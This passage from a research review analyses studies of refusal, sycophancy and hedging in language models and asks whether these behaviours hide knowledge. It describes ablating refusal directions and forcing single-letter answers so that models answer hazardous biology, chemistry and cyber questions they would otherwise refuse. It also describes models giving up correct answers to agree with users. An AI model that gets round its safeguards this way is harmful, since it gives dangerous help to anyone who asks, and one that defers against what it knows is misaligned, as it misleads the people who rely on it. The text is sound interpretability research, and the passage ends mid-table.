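The refusal direction also varies with the reason for refusing. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions too incomplete to answer, and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any one of them made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. The effects differed mainly in the wording of the replies. The direction for requests that treat the model as human produced replies about not being human, and the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion.

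Removing the directions gave very different results. Joad and colleagues took requests from all the categories that each model had refused, and counted how many it stopped refusing:

| Source of the direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Incomplete questions | 1.3% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
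| A mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Geometry can explain why causing refusals is easier than stopping them. Suppose that 11 directions of length 1 all have a cosine of 0.5 with one another. Each then has a cosine of √((1 + 10 × 0.5)/11) = 0.74 with their average, which represents the direction they share. Adding any of them therefore moves the activations far along this shared direction. Removing one has much less effect, because an activation that lies along another keeps √(1 − 0.5²) = 87% of its length. Stopping every kind of refusal requires removing the shared direction itself, which the mixed direction approximates. Joad and colleagues found further evidence for this structure using sparse autoencoders. A small core of features was active across the categories, while many others were active in only one or a few.

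It remains unclear how much removing the safety direction alone affects refusals. Joad and colleagues also describe refusals of unsafe requests as collapsing when they removed it, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% figure for Gemma.

Fewer refusals also do not necessarily mean more information. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) compared how Gemma 2 9B refuses harmful requests with how it refuses questions about itself, such as what its system prompt is. Disabling 250 sparse autoencoder features linked to harmful requests cut refusals of those requests from 100% to 55% but left refusals of questions about the model at 100%. Disabling 250 features linked to questions about the model cut refusals of those questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Disabling random features changed neither rate. The tests used only 10 to 20 prompts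 of each kind.

In the second case, however, a judging model rated the answers as disclosing hardly more than before. Outright refusals fell from 65% to 40% of the replies, but evasions rose from 35% to 50%, leaving only 10% that were neither. Someone who counted only refusal phrases might have concluded that the model was now revealing what it had withheld. The two kinds of refusal are also separate, so removing a harm-related direction before asking a model about its introspection or feelings may leave another refusal in place.

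### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A refusal direction might represent the judgement that a request is harmful, the decision to refuse it, or both. According to Khindkar and Povarova, Zhao and colleagues reported in 2025 that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, at different token positions. Joad and colleagues cite a similar result by Zhang and Sun (2026), who split refusal into one direction for detecting harm and another for carrying out the refusal.

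Two observations by Arditi and colleagues are consistent with this. Base models seldom refuse requests, but they do distinguish harmful ones from harmless ones. And when the researchers showed the ablated Llama 3 8B five requests and asked which it would accept, it said it would reject the same three as the original model, although its reasons no longer made sense and it would probably have complied with all five. This was a single example, and the model may only have been repeating what it had learned to say about itself.

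The distinction matters for P2 because removing a decision to refuse should leave the model's reading of the question intact, whereas removing a judgement of harm changes that reading and could alter the content of the answer. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction at every layer and token position, so their experiment cannot distinguish between the two.

### Cultural knowledge behind refusals

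Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) claim directly that refusal conceals knowledge in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*. They argue that models often form an accurate estimate of public opinion in a country and that safety training then stops them from expressing it. They call this the "alignment veto".

To test it, they put 864 survey questions to 26 models. The questions came from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, which supplied 1.53 million human responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. The researchers classed 47 questions as benign and 29 as sensitive, the latter on topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence and religious tolerance. They scored each answer by its distance from the national average:

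score = 1 − |model's answer − survey mean| / range of the scale

If the survey mean is 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 4, an answer of 3 scores 1 − 0.6/3 = 0.8. When a model refused to answer, Zahraei and colleagues took the probabilities it had assigned to the valid options as the first token of its reply, rescaled them to add up to 1, and used the probability-weighted average of the options as the model's unspoken answer.

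Post-trained models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. On the sensitive questions, the answers that models withheld when they refused scored 0.718 on average, and the answers they gave openly scored 0.690. In a comparison of refused and answered cases of the same question, using token probabilities for both, the withheld answers scored 0.025 higher (p = 0.025). This advantage disappeared on a wider set of 222 sensitive questions. Human annotators found that 27% of a sample of supposed refusals contained an answer, but excluding such cases raised the advantage to 0.030.

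An advantage of 0.025 is small for a measure this noisy. In a test with one model, reversing the order of the options changed a question's score by 0.147 on average, which is why Zahraei and colleagues rely only on averages over many questions. The score can also be high for an uninformative answer. If the survey mean is 2.6 on a four-point scale, a model that gives every option the same probability averages 2.5 and scores 0.97, whereas a firm answer of 4 scores 0.53. The researchers therefore also compared whole distributions. These were closer to the survey for refused questions too, but a flat distribution can also score well on such measures when people's opinions are divided.

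Another of their tests is more informative about P3, the premise that the answer draws on information the model already had. For example, if a model is withholding knowledge about Egypt, its withheld answer should favour the most common Egyptian response over those of other countries. For most models, it did so only slightly or not at all. The models may therefore be withholding mostly a general impression of the region, or just a moderate guess.

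The evidence for P1 is stronger. Olmo 3 32B refused 9% of sensitive questions after supervised fine-tuning, 19% after DPO and 36% after reinforcement learning. The answers it still gave did not become less accurate, scoring 0.60, 0.67 and 0.67 at those stages. However, the base model scored only 0.48, perhaps because it was bad at using the answer scale. If anything was suppressed here, the later stages of post-training suppressed what an earlier stage had made available.

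Zahraei and colleagues report no accuracy score for the answers that appeared when they intervened on the refusal direction, so their paper does not test P4. They list 15 accurate answers to questions that a model had refused, but they obtained these by changing the prompt. Instead of telling the model to imagine being Jordanian, for example, they asked how an average Jordanian would respond. All 15 score at least 0.97, but they are selected examples. Across the sensitive questions, the third-person wording reduced refusals from 24.1% to 17.6% and raised the average score by only 0.03.

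### The random-direction control

Zahraei and colleagues also intervened on the models while they generated text. In the first experiment, they added different multiples of the refusal direction to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many of 20 questions it refused:

| Multiple added | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions refused | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 20 |

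They describe this as moving refusal from 0% to 100%. But the unmodified model refused only three questions, so most of the change comes from adding refusals. The only evidence that the opposite push releases answers comes from those three questions. An automatic check also classed 11 of the 20 replies at −1.0 as incoherent.

In the second experiment, they removed the direction at one layer at a time, again with 20 questions per layer. In Tulu 3 8B after DPO, this eliminated 80–100% of refusals, depending on the layer, and reached 100% only at layer 17. Removing five random directions at that layer instead eliminated 88% on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the refusal direction eliminated 95–100% of refusals, and no layer did significantly better than its random control.

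The difference between 100% and 88% is two or three questions out of 20, measured at the best of 32 layers. Zahraei and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0006, which is presumably so low because the five random directions differed little from one another. If the questions are treated as the sample, 20 out of 20 is not significantly different from 18 out of 20.

It is also strange that random directions worked so well. Activations in this model have 4,096 dimensions, so removing a random direction takes away on average only 1/4,096 of an activation's squared length, which should change almost nothing. The most likely explanation is that the refusals were unstable. If the researchers chose questions that a model had refused earlier, most of the refusals might have disappeared on a second attempt without any intervention. The first experiment supports this explanation, since the unmodified Llama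 refused only 3 of its 20 questions. Rerunning the unmodified model as a control would settle the matter. As it stands, the experiment is weak evidence that the refusal direction was responsible, and it does not support the claim that removing that direction released knowledge.

A third experiment gives better evidence of a mechanism. Zahraei and colleagues found 48 cases in which Tulu refused a question about one country but answered it about another. They copied activations at one layer from the answered prompt into the refused one, and the model then answered in 42 cases. Copying in the opposite direction turned an answer into a refusal in only 7 cases. The activations at that layer evidently influence whether the model answers, but the copied activations come from a prompt about a different country, so they may carry that country's answer. The researchers counted answers without checking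 which country they fitted, and the cases covered just eight questions.

### Asking for a single letter

A change to the prompt can suppress refusal as effectively as ablation. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They used both a multiple-choice form, with four options and a demand for a single letter, and an open form without options. Llama refused in about 10% of its open replies and Qwen in about 1%, but both almost never refused in the multiple-choice form. Llama almost never refused even the multiple-choice versions of questions it had refused in more than half of its ten open attempts, and it answered those questions correctly about as often as the rest.

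The researchers then varied the prompt for 154 questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when they were multiple choice. When the prompt listed the options without demanding a letter, the probability that the reply would begin like a refusal was still about 0.5. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced that probability to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

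The activations changed correspondingly. At layer 11, the questions that Llama usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11–0.12 with the refusal direction in open form, but only about 0.04 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 of harmless prompts. A few layers later, the model's choice of letter was largely fixed. Epifantsev and colleagues suggest that choosing a letter competes with refusing. To test this, they disabled the ten attention heads (separate units of the attention step) that contributed most to the letters. The probability of a refusal rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had little effect. This is some evidence of competition, but 0.05 is far below the 0.5 that the model reached without the instruction, and the effect did not appear in Qwen.

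The same model can therefore look cautious in an open test and unrestrained in a multiple-choice one, because the multiple-choice score measures what it can recognise while the open refusal rate measures what it will write. Comparing the two gives better evidence of concealed knowledge than the survey experiments do. The benchmark supplies an answer key, as P4 requires, and the model picks the right option for many questions that it refuses to answer openly, which supports P3. Epifantsev and colleagues also found that removing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter almost unchanged. This supports P2, because it suggests that the direction does not carry the answers.

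However, guessing yields 25% on questions with four options, and Calderon and colleagues found with reversed questions that recognising an answer is easier than producing it. A model that picks the right letter might still give a wrong answer in its own words. Testing this would require removing the refusal direction, asking the open questions and grading the replies against the key. Epifantsev and colleagues removed the direction, and refusals of the open questions became less likely, but they do not report whether the answers were correct.

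## Deference to the user: whether the correct answer survives underneath

Deference can give a clearer test of suppressed knowledge than refusal, because the model often gives the correct answer before it defers. It then switches to a wrong answer when the user objects without giving a reason. The model may still represent the correct answer internally when it gives the wrong one, or the objection may have changed the answer it represents.

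### Four behaviours called sycophancy

Researchers use "sycophancy" for several behaviours: agreeing with an opinion (such as that cats are better than dogs), agreeing with a false claim (such as that 18 − 12 is 5), praising the user, and capitulating, which means giving up a correct answer under pushback. Agreement with false claims and capitulation can hide a correct answer. Reducing the other two behaviours does not uncover suppressed facts, because opinions have no correct answer and a model can praise the user whatever it answers.

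### Signs that the answer survives

One check is to ask the question again outside the conversation. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) reports this check for conversations in which the user presupposes something false. When two models had to choose between the false presupposition and its correction, they chose the correction more than 98% of the time, and more than 95% of the time for conversations in which they had yielded on the first turn. The models therefore did not yield out of ignorance, although choosing between two statements is easier than producing an answer. The check cannot show whether the correct answer stays active during the conversation.

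Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked for the correct answer inside the model. They gave seven models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic subjects, and added that the user believed a particular wrong option. The models chose that option 63.7% of the time on average. Random guessing would produce 25%, and the models would have got some of the questions wrong anyway, so only part of the 63.7% reflects lost knowledge. Post-training cannot be the whole cause, because the seven included two base models, OPT and Pythia, and no model agreed less than 46.6% of the time. This weakens P1.

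Wang, Li and colleagues traced the decision in Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to show which option the model would choose if it stopped there. When the user stated no opinion, the model began to prefer the correct option around layers 16 to 19. When the user stated one, the preference for the user's option grew instead, and the correct option never gained a strong lead. The opinion seems to have kept the correct answer from forming, although the researchers call this an override of learned knowledge.

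They also copied the activation at layer 32 from a run without the opinion into a run with it, which reduced agreement by 36%. However, layer 32 is the model's last layer, where the model in the run without the opinion was about to give its ordinary answer, so the copy may simply have transferred the correct answer.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) gives stronger evidence that some knowledge survives when a model defers to the user. In each of twelve models, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how differently they responded to true and false statements, and again by how differently they responded to users with right and wrong beliefs. Depending on the model, 40–87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings. Disabling the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B raised its agreement with false beliefs from 28% to 81% but barely changed its accuracy in evaluating facts (69%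 to 70%), so the model had evidently been using these heads to resist the user. However, the heads signal that the user is wrong without supplying the correct answer, and a model can register that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without producing "Canberra".

Pandey's experiments also show that a direction's name can mislead. The "sycophancy direction" here is the average activation when the user is wrong minus the average when the user is right. Projecting it out of Gemma 2 27B raised sycophantic agreement from 10.5% to 100%. Removing the direction made answers less honest because it seems to carry the model's recognition of the user's error.

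The shared heads also persisted when post-training changed. Meta updated the post-training between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B, and sycophancy fell tenfold, but the rankings still overlapped. Post-training may mainly determine how much the error signal influences the reply.

Probes need more caution here than they do on single questions. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) reports that activations in reasoning models predict how strongly a model favours the correct answer over the user's at that point in its reasoning, explaining up to 74% of the variance, but that preference may simply have shifted towards the user. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's first answers were correct, then applied it unchanged after the user had replied. On Qwen2.5 7B, the probe's score rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it stuck to a wrong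 one. The probe seemed to follow whichever answer the model was keeping. The pattern did not hold on new questions for four other models, so it may not be general, but it shows that what a correctness probe measures can change during a conversation.

### Whether the behaviours share a direction

If all forms of sycophancy lay along one direction, researchers could find that direction using opinions, which are easy to collect, and remove it to study facts. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested part of this assumption by computing difference-in-means directions for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. They used only problems that the model solved correctly when nobody suggested an answer. In Qwen3 30B, the two agreement directions were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine of about 0.99, and nearly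 perpendicular by layer 25, at 0.07. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both throughout.

Steering along the false-agreement direction changed false agreement by an average of 17 percentage points across layers, and the other behaviours by about one. But Qwen almost never agreed with false claims before steering, so the experiment added sycophancy and had no lost answers to recover. Agreement with true claims and agreement with false ones differ only in whether the claim is true, so the gap between their directions may partly be the difference between true and false statements. In a harder test, where Qwen agreed with misinformation in 49.8% of its replies before steering, the false-agreement direction again mainly affected false agreement, with a selectivity ratio of 4.5. But this ratio doesn't measure how many correct answers replaced the false ones.

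Yielding to the user on facts and yielding on opinions share a direction in some models but not in others. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026), users pushed back after a model had either corrected a false claim or taken a neutral position on an opinion. The directions for yielding in the two situations had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma 3 12B and −0.11 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Llama, steering with the opinion direction changed the rate of opinion sycophancy by 59 points, while steering with the factual direction changed it by only 19. Using the two directions separately reduced factual sycophancy to 9% and opinion sycophancy to 7%, compared with 11% and 14% for a single combined direction.

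The steering results are more convincing than the cosines. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) initially found a cosine of 0.785 between two directions related to changing an answer. When Lee shuffled the labels and repeated the calculation, the cosines were still between 0.6 and 0.9, because the dimensions of a model's activations are strongly correlated. Lee withdrew the measurement. A high cosine between the directions for two behaviours is therefore weak evidence without the same comparison for shuffled labels.

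### Attention heads and the residual stream

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, come closest to counting how many abandoned correct answers steering restores. They asked Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B questions from TruthfulQA, expressed polite doubt about each answer, and had a judging model grade the answers given before and after the doubt. They trained probes to detect when a model gave in and steered against the probes' directions, either in a few attention heads in the middle layers or in the residual stream.

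Genadi and colleagues report how many correct answers the models lost, but under steering they do not separately report how many wrong answers the models corrected. Their accuracy figures, which all fit a test set of 164 questions, imply the following counts:

| Intervention | Gemma: correct answers lost | Gemma: wrong answers corrected | Llama: correct answers lost | Llama: wrong answers corrected |
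|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 of 86 | 19 of 78 | 44 of 85 | 20 of 79 |
| Random direction, heads | 37 of 82 | 25 of 82 | 38 of 89 | 13 of 75 |
| Probe direction, residual stream | 35 of 85 | 27 of 79 | 38 of 86 | 16 of 78 |
| Probe direction, heads | 31 of 90 | 29 of 74 | 21 of 84 | 18 of 80 |

In Llama, steering the heads cut the share of correct answers lost from 52% to 25%. The model still corrected wrong answers about as often as before, so steering had not just made it less likely to change any answer. This is good evidence that many of the lost answers were still available, although steering with a random direction also reduced the losses somewhat. In Gemma, the number of lost answers hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from corrections, which also became more common with a random direction.

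In some cases the wording remained deferential even though the answer did not change. When asked whether the T-Rex lived closer in time to the Stegosaurus or to humans, the steered Gemma still output an apology to the user, then repeated its correct answer, humans.

Steering the residual stream had much less effect than steering attention heads, even though a probe on the residual stream detected capitulation in Gemma with 99.6% accuracy. Genadi and colleagues suggest that steering heads works better because heads move information between tokens. The heads with the most accurate probes attended mainly to the user's objection and the model's apology. Steering the heads helped less on other benchmarks. On MMLU, it reduced Llama's losses from 63.9% to 58.8%, while a prompt instructing the model to stay truthful reduced them to 58.3%. Steering Gemma along a truthfulness direction made it more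 accurate but did not reduce its losses.

### Directions borrowed from personas

Directions that were not computed from sycophancy can still reduce it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared a direction computed from sycophancy with directions that other researchers had computed from models playing roles such as Skeptic and Judge. On philosophical opinions, the directions for three critical roles reduced the log-odds of agreement 68% as much as the sycophancy direction did in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. Yet the role directions were nearly perpendicular to the sycophancy direction, with cosines below 0.17 in absolute value.

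Because such different directions have similar effects, it is doubtful that either simply removes deference. Steering towards a skeptical persona may add a tendency to disagree. In Qwen, random directions also reduced sycophancy, by widely varying amounts, and the role directions reduced it by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations more than the random average.

The main experiment used philosophical opinions, which have no answer key, so it could not recover any correct answers. Kelkar and colleagues also tested eight true and eight false factual claims, to see what happened when the user was right. With the Skeptic or Judge direction added, Qwen gave the correct fact for all 16. Some of the false claims were easy to reject, such as that water is a chemical element. Since the unmodified model also got all 16 right, the test could reveal serious damage from adding a direction but not a recovered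 answer.

### Testing both sides of a topic

In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) looked for damage more systematically, using two opposing statements on each of 25 topics. The prompt told Llama 3 8B to act as a friend in a casual conversation, gave one of the statements as the user's view, and asked whether the model agreed. A model that agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats is following the user. Llama agreed 90% of the time that books are better than movies, which a one-sided test would count as sycophancy. But it usually rejected the reverse, so it had a stable preference.

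Buchan subtracted the model's mean activation for agreement from its mean for disagreement at layer 8, and added twice the resulting direction while the model wrote its replies. If the direction carried only deference, agreement with facts should not change. If it carried only disagreement, agreement with facts and with sycophantic items should fall equally. If it carried general disagreement but some answers were easier to change than others, both should fall, but by different amounts.

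The third outcome occurred. On the seven topics where Llama had agreed with both sides, its agreement started at 93% and fell by 89%. Its agreement with correct factual statements, such as that the Earth is round, started at 96% and fell by 14%. (In another breakdown in the same paper, agreement with correct facts fell by 20%.) Since the two starting levels were similar, a higher starting point doesn't explain the larger fall in sycophantic agreement. In a smaller control with random directions, the two falls differed by 7 points instead of 75.

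A test with only the false version of each fact would have missed the damage, because Llama accepted fewer than 6% of the false statements before steering and that rate had little room to fall. The result counts against P2, because the direction pushes the model to say no whether or not the statement is true.

Steering also did not reveal a hidden opinion. Llama went from agreeing with both sides of the sycophantic topics to rejecting both, which is just as uninformative. Changing the prompt was more effective, because the deference had come largely from the instruction to be a casual friend. When Buchan replaced that instruction with a neutral question, agreement on these topics fell to 5% without steering. Under the neutral prompt, steering at half the strength cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%.

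Llama represented the two kinds of agreement differently. The main directions of variation in their activations overlapped about half as much as those of random groupings (0.15 against 0.32, where 1 means identical). But Buchan's steering direction extended about equally into both, so it could not single out the sycophantic kind. Buchan suggests that the difference may lie in a few attention heads whose contributions are diluted in the residual stream, which would fit the results of Genadi and colleagues. The difference may instead emerge only as the model writes its reply. The finding is limited to one model, since the same method barely worked on Mistral 7B, where it reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%.

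### When the user is right to object

A user may also object to an answer that is wrong. Lee tested both cases by replying to every answer with the same unsupported doubt. In Qwen3 4B, one direction made the model less likely to change its answer, whether the answer was right or wrong. It reduced the share of correct answers that the model gave up from 6.1% to 0%, and the share of wrong answers that it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Accuracy did not change.

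Lee ran this steering test without letting the model reason before its second answer, and reply length matters a great deal. When Qwen3 4B had at most 96 tokens in which to respond to the doubt, it corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers. With 1,024 tokens it corrected 43.2%, while the share of correct answers it gave up rose only from 8.4% to 13.6%. The overall effect of pushback depends on the model's initial accuracy a, the correction rate c and the capitulation rate k:

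change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

With a = 0.66, c = 0.432 and k = 0.136, the change in accuracy is 0.147 − 0.090, a gain of about 5.7 percentage points. Pushback would lower accuracy only if the model's initial accuracy exceeded c/(c + k), or 76%. An intervention that stops a model from changing its answers can therefore lose more correct answers than it preserves.

Lee then tried to steer the model only when its first answer was probably right. With perfect knowledge of which answers were right, this would have raised accuracy by 6.9 points, but using the best available predictor raised it by only 0.4 points.

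If the user supplied the correct answer, a correction also does not show that the model knew it. Tran followed 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5 7B had repeated when asked again. Further re-asking corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75–95%, depending on the wording. Lee's higher correction rates came from multiple-choice questions, which include the correct option, and longer replies, which give a model room to work out the answer.

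These results fit a different account of deference, in which a model treats the user's claim as evidence and gives it too much weight. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for this account in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They tested GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 by adding a false claim to questions that the models normally answered correctly. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than from the user. When a source and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer sided with the source more often than with the user.

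Shapira, Cheng and Orgad told the models that only a private grader would see their answers and that only correctness counted. The false claim still influenced the answers about as much as when the user could see them. This makes deliberate flattery less likely, because models that were withholding the correct answer to please the user should have given it when the user could not see the reply. It doesn't rule out suppression, since a trained habit of agreeing could persist even then.

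Attempts to reduce sycophancy also made the models less responsive to reliable sources. The drops in sycophancy and in responsiveness were correlated at 0.87 to 0.90 across system prompts and, for open models, activation steering. Much of what looks like a separate habit of deference may be part of how models use new information. If so, ablating it would change how a model forms an answer as well as whether it expresses one.

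### A direction that disappears on new questions

All of these interventions assume that the direction exists. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, checked this for Qwen2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. They asked trivia questions and challenged each answer with bare doubt, a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal or the opinion of others. The models replaced correct answers with wrong ones in 41.8% and 43.1% of cases, but corrected wrong answers in only 12.5% and 14.0%. A judging model graded the replies, because a text search for the correct answer "Mars" would count "not Mars, but Venus" as correct. Such a search would have underestimated capitulation by 18 to 24 points.

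Aamir and Bin Adil then looked for a direction in the model's activations, taken just before its second answer, that separated cases where it was about to capitulate from cases where it was about to hold firm. They measured the separation with AUROC, which counts pairs in the same way as Gekhman and colleagues' K. Each pair has one capitulation and one case in which the model held firm, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the capitulation scores higher along the direction. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

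In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, Qwen's direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the data used to compute it. This is weak evidence, because activations in this model have 1,536 dimensions. With so many dimensions and so few cases, a difference in means can separate almost any two groups, since each case helps determine its own group's average. It was also suspicious that the AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer.

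Testing on new cases normally exposes this problem, but only if they differ enough from the cases used to compute the direction. Each question appeared in up to four conversations that differed only in the style of pushback. If three of them are used to compute the direction and the fourth to test it, a good score may reflect features of the question itself. To prevent this, Aamir and Bin Adil held out all the conversations about a question together, and the pilot AUROC fell to 0.53.

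They also ran a shuffled-label test. They randomly reassigned the labels "capitulated" and "held firm" among the conversations about each question, repeated the whole procedure 20 times, and recorded the AUROCs. Since these labels mean nothing, the results show what the method produces by chance. A real direction should exceed their average by at least two standard deviations. Aamir and Bin Adil also set a minimum of 0.70 in advance for a direction worth using. As a control, they applied the same procedure to a difference that certainly exists, between conversations with and without pushback. The results on the larger data set were:

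| AUROC | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|
| Capitulation, same data | 0.623 | 0.708 |
| Capitulation, held-out questions | 0.582 | 0.548 |
| Threshold from shuffled labels | 0.574 | 0.581 |
| Control direction, held-out questions | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Llama's direction did no better than chance. Qwen's barely passed the shuffled-label threshold, and that may be luck, because 0.582 is the best result from 28 layers. The control shows that the procedure can find a direction, though the presence of an extra message is much easier to detect than an impending change of answer. Aamir and Bin Adil had decided to run an ablation only if the direction passed, so they ran none.

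Models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters may lack a direction that larger ones have. The signal may also lie in individual attention heads, in several dimensions at once, or in activations that arise only as the model writes its reply. Genadi and colleagues built near-perfect probes for models with 3 and 4 billion parameters, but their results don't settle the question. Their examples include the model's second answer, so the probes may be detecting that the model has already given in.

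Lee's larger models offer a fairer comparison because Lee's probes used activations from before the model's first answer, when it could not yet have capitulated. For Qwen3 4B, the model's confidence in its first answer predicted capitulation with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.80, depending on reply length, and adding a probe raised this to between 0.80 and 0.84. Much of the predictable capitulation therefore involves answers that the model had little confidence in. But even with long replies, Qwen3 4B abandoned 11.3% of the correct answers to which it had assigned a probability of at least 90%. These answers are the best candidates for suppressed knowledge, because doubt hardly explains why the model gave them up.

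## Hedging: expressed doubt and internal confidence

When an assistant replies "I'm not sure, but possibly Bournemouth", it may have a firm answer, a weak guess or hardly any idea. Removing a hedging direction can make the wording equally firm in all three cases. Whether the new answer is evidence of suppressed knowledge therefore depends on how the model's wording relates to its internal confidence, which researchers measure in several ways.

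### Four measures of doubt

One measure of confidence is the probability that the model gives a particular answer. Since the same answer can be worded in many ways, researchers often sample several replies and group them by meaning. If 9 of 10 replies name Bournemouth, the probability is about 90%. Semantic entropy measures how much the replies differ in meaning, and is zero when they all mean the same thing.

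A model may have an internal estimate of whether its answer is right. Researchers try to measure this estimate with a probe or by asking the model to rate its answer. The doubt the model expresses in words is separate. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, define it as 1 minus the probability a listener would assign to the claim after hearing the answer. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" therefore expresses more doubt than "Bournemouth". The model can also decline to answer, depending on how confident it is and how much confidence it requires.

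Measures of a model's confidence often disagree. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models four-option questions about obscure facts. The probability of the chosen option and the model's rating of its own answer correlated at only 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict when a model would decline to answer, though the ratings were worse than the probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. In Gemma, a probe on the activations just before the answer was no better at this than the probability (AUROC 0.59 against 0.62). The probe therefore gave no evidence that Gemma's decisions to decline drew on better information than the probability provides.

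Combining semantic entropy with a measure of doubtful wording can also falsely suggest that a model is hiding certainty. A model that always replies "I don't know" has a semantic entropy of zero, because its replies all mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues point out that the low entropy in this case is an artifact of the measure.

### Calibration and post-training

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The usual measure of miscalibration, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

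ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 95% confidence and gets 57 right, and gives 40 answers with 90% confidence and gets 25 right. In the first bin, accuracy equals confidence. In the second, accuracy is 62.5%, so the ECE is 0.4 × |0.625 − 0.9| = 0.11.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds that base models are well calibrated even over the meanings of open-ended answers, although they are trained only to predict the next token. On 22,267 factual questions, *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) counted only 38 to 104 high-confidence errors per base model, less than 0.5%. Post-training usually makes calibration worse. In the same paper, it raised the ECE from 0.017 to 0.264 in Mistral Nemo 12B and from 0.018 to 0.262 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the post-trained models gave some invented answers probabilities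 above 95%.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) asked models for their confidence explicitly, and the post-trained ones were worse calibrated with or without a chat template, so the chat format does not explain the change. Scoring may be part of the cause. As *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. The pattern is not universal, since *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites earlier studies that found underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

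It is unclear how post-training changes confidence inside the model. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, units in the last layer that make the output probabilities more or less extreme while barely changing their order. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, so these neurons cannot account for the difference in confidence. *BaseCal* (2026) found overconfidence at several stages of Olmo 2's post-training and reduced it using signals from the base model.

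These results complicate the idea that post-training makes models too doubtful. Post-training may well add hedges to their wording, but it tends to make the probabilities they assign to their answers too high. A high probability for a hedged answer is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge in an assistant than in a base model.

### A direction for doubtful wording

Ji and colleagues looked for a direction that controls expressed doubt in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They used a prompt that encouraged the models to express uncertainty, had a larger model rate the doubt in each answer, and computed the difference in mean activations between questions that got doubtful answers and questions that got firm ones. Adding the direction made answers more doubtful, and subtracting it made them firmer. A direction computed from one set of trivia questions also worked on two others, so it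 does not depend on particular facts, but it may partly represent how obscure a question is.

The wording was often a poor guide to the model's uncertainty. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between expressed doubt and semantic entropy was 0.59 on TriviaQA, a standard set of trivia questions, but 0.05 on PopQA, where the model declined far more often. This leaves room for hedges that conceal firm answers, but also for firm wording that conceals doubt, which was the problem Ji and colleagues wanted to solve. They added the direction when a model's answers varied more than its wording suggested. The table shows how the replies changed, as averages over three sets of questions:

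| Model | Wrong answers | Correct answers | Declined |
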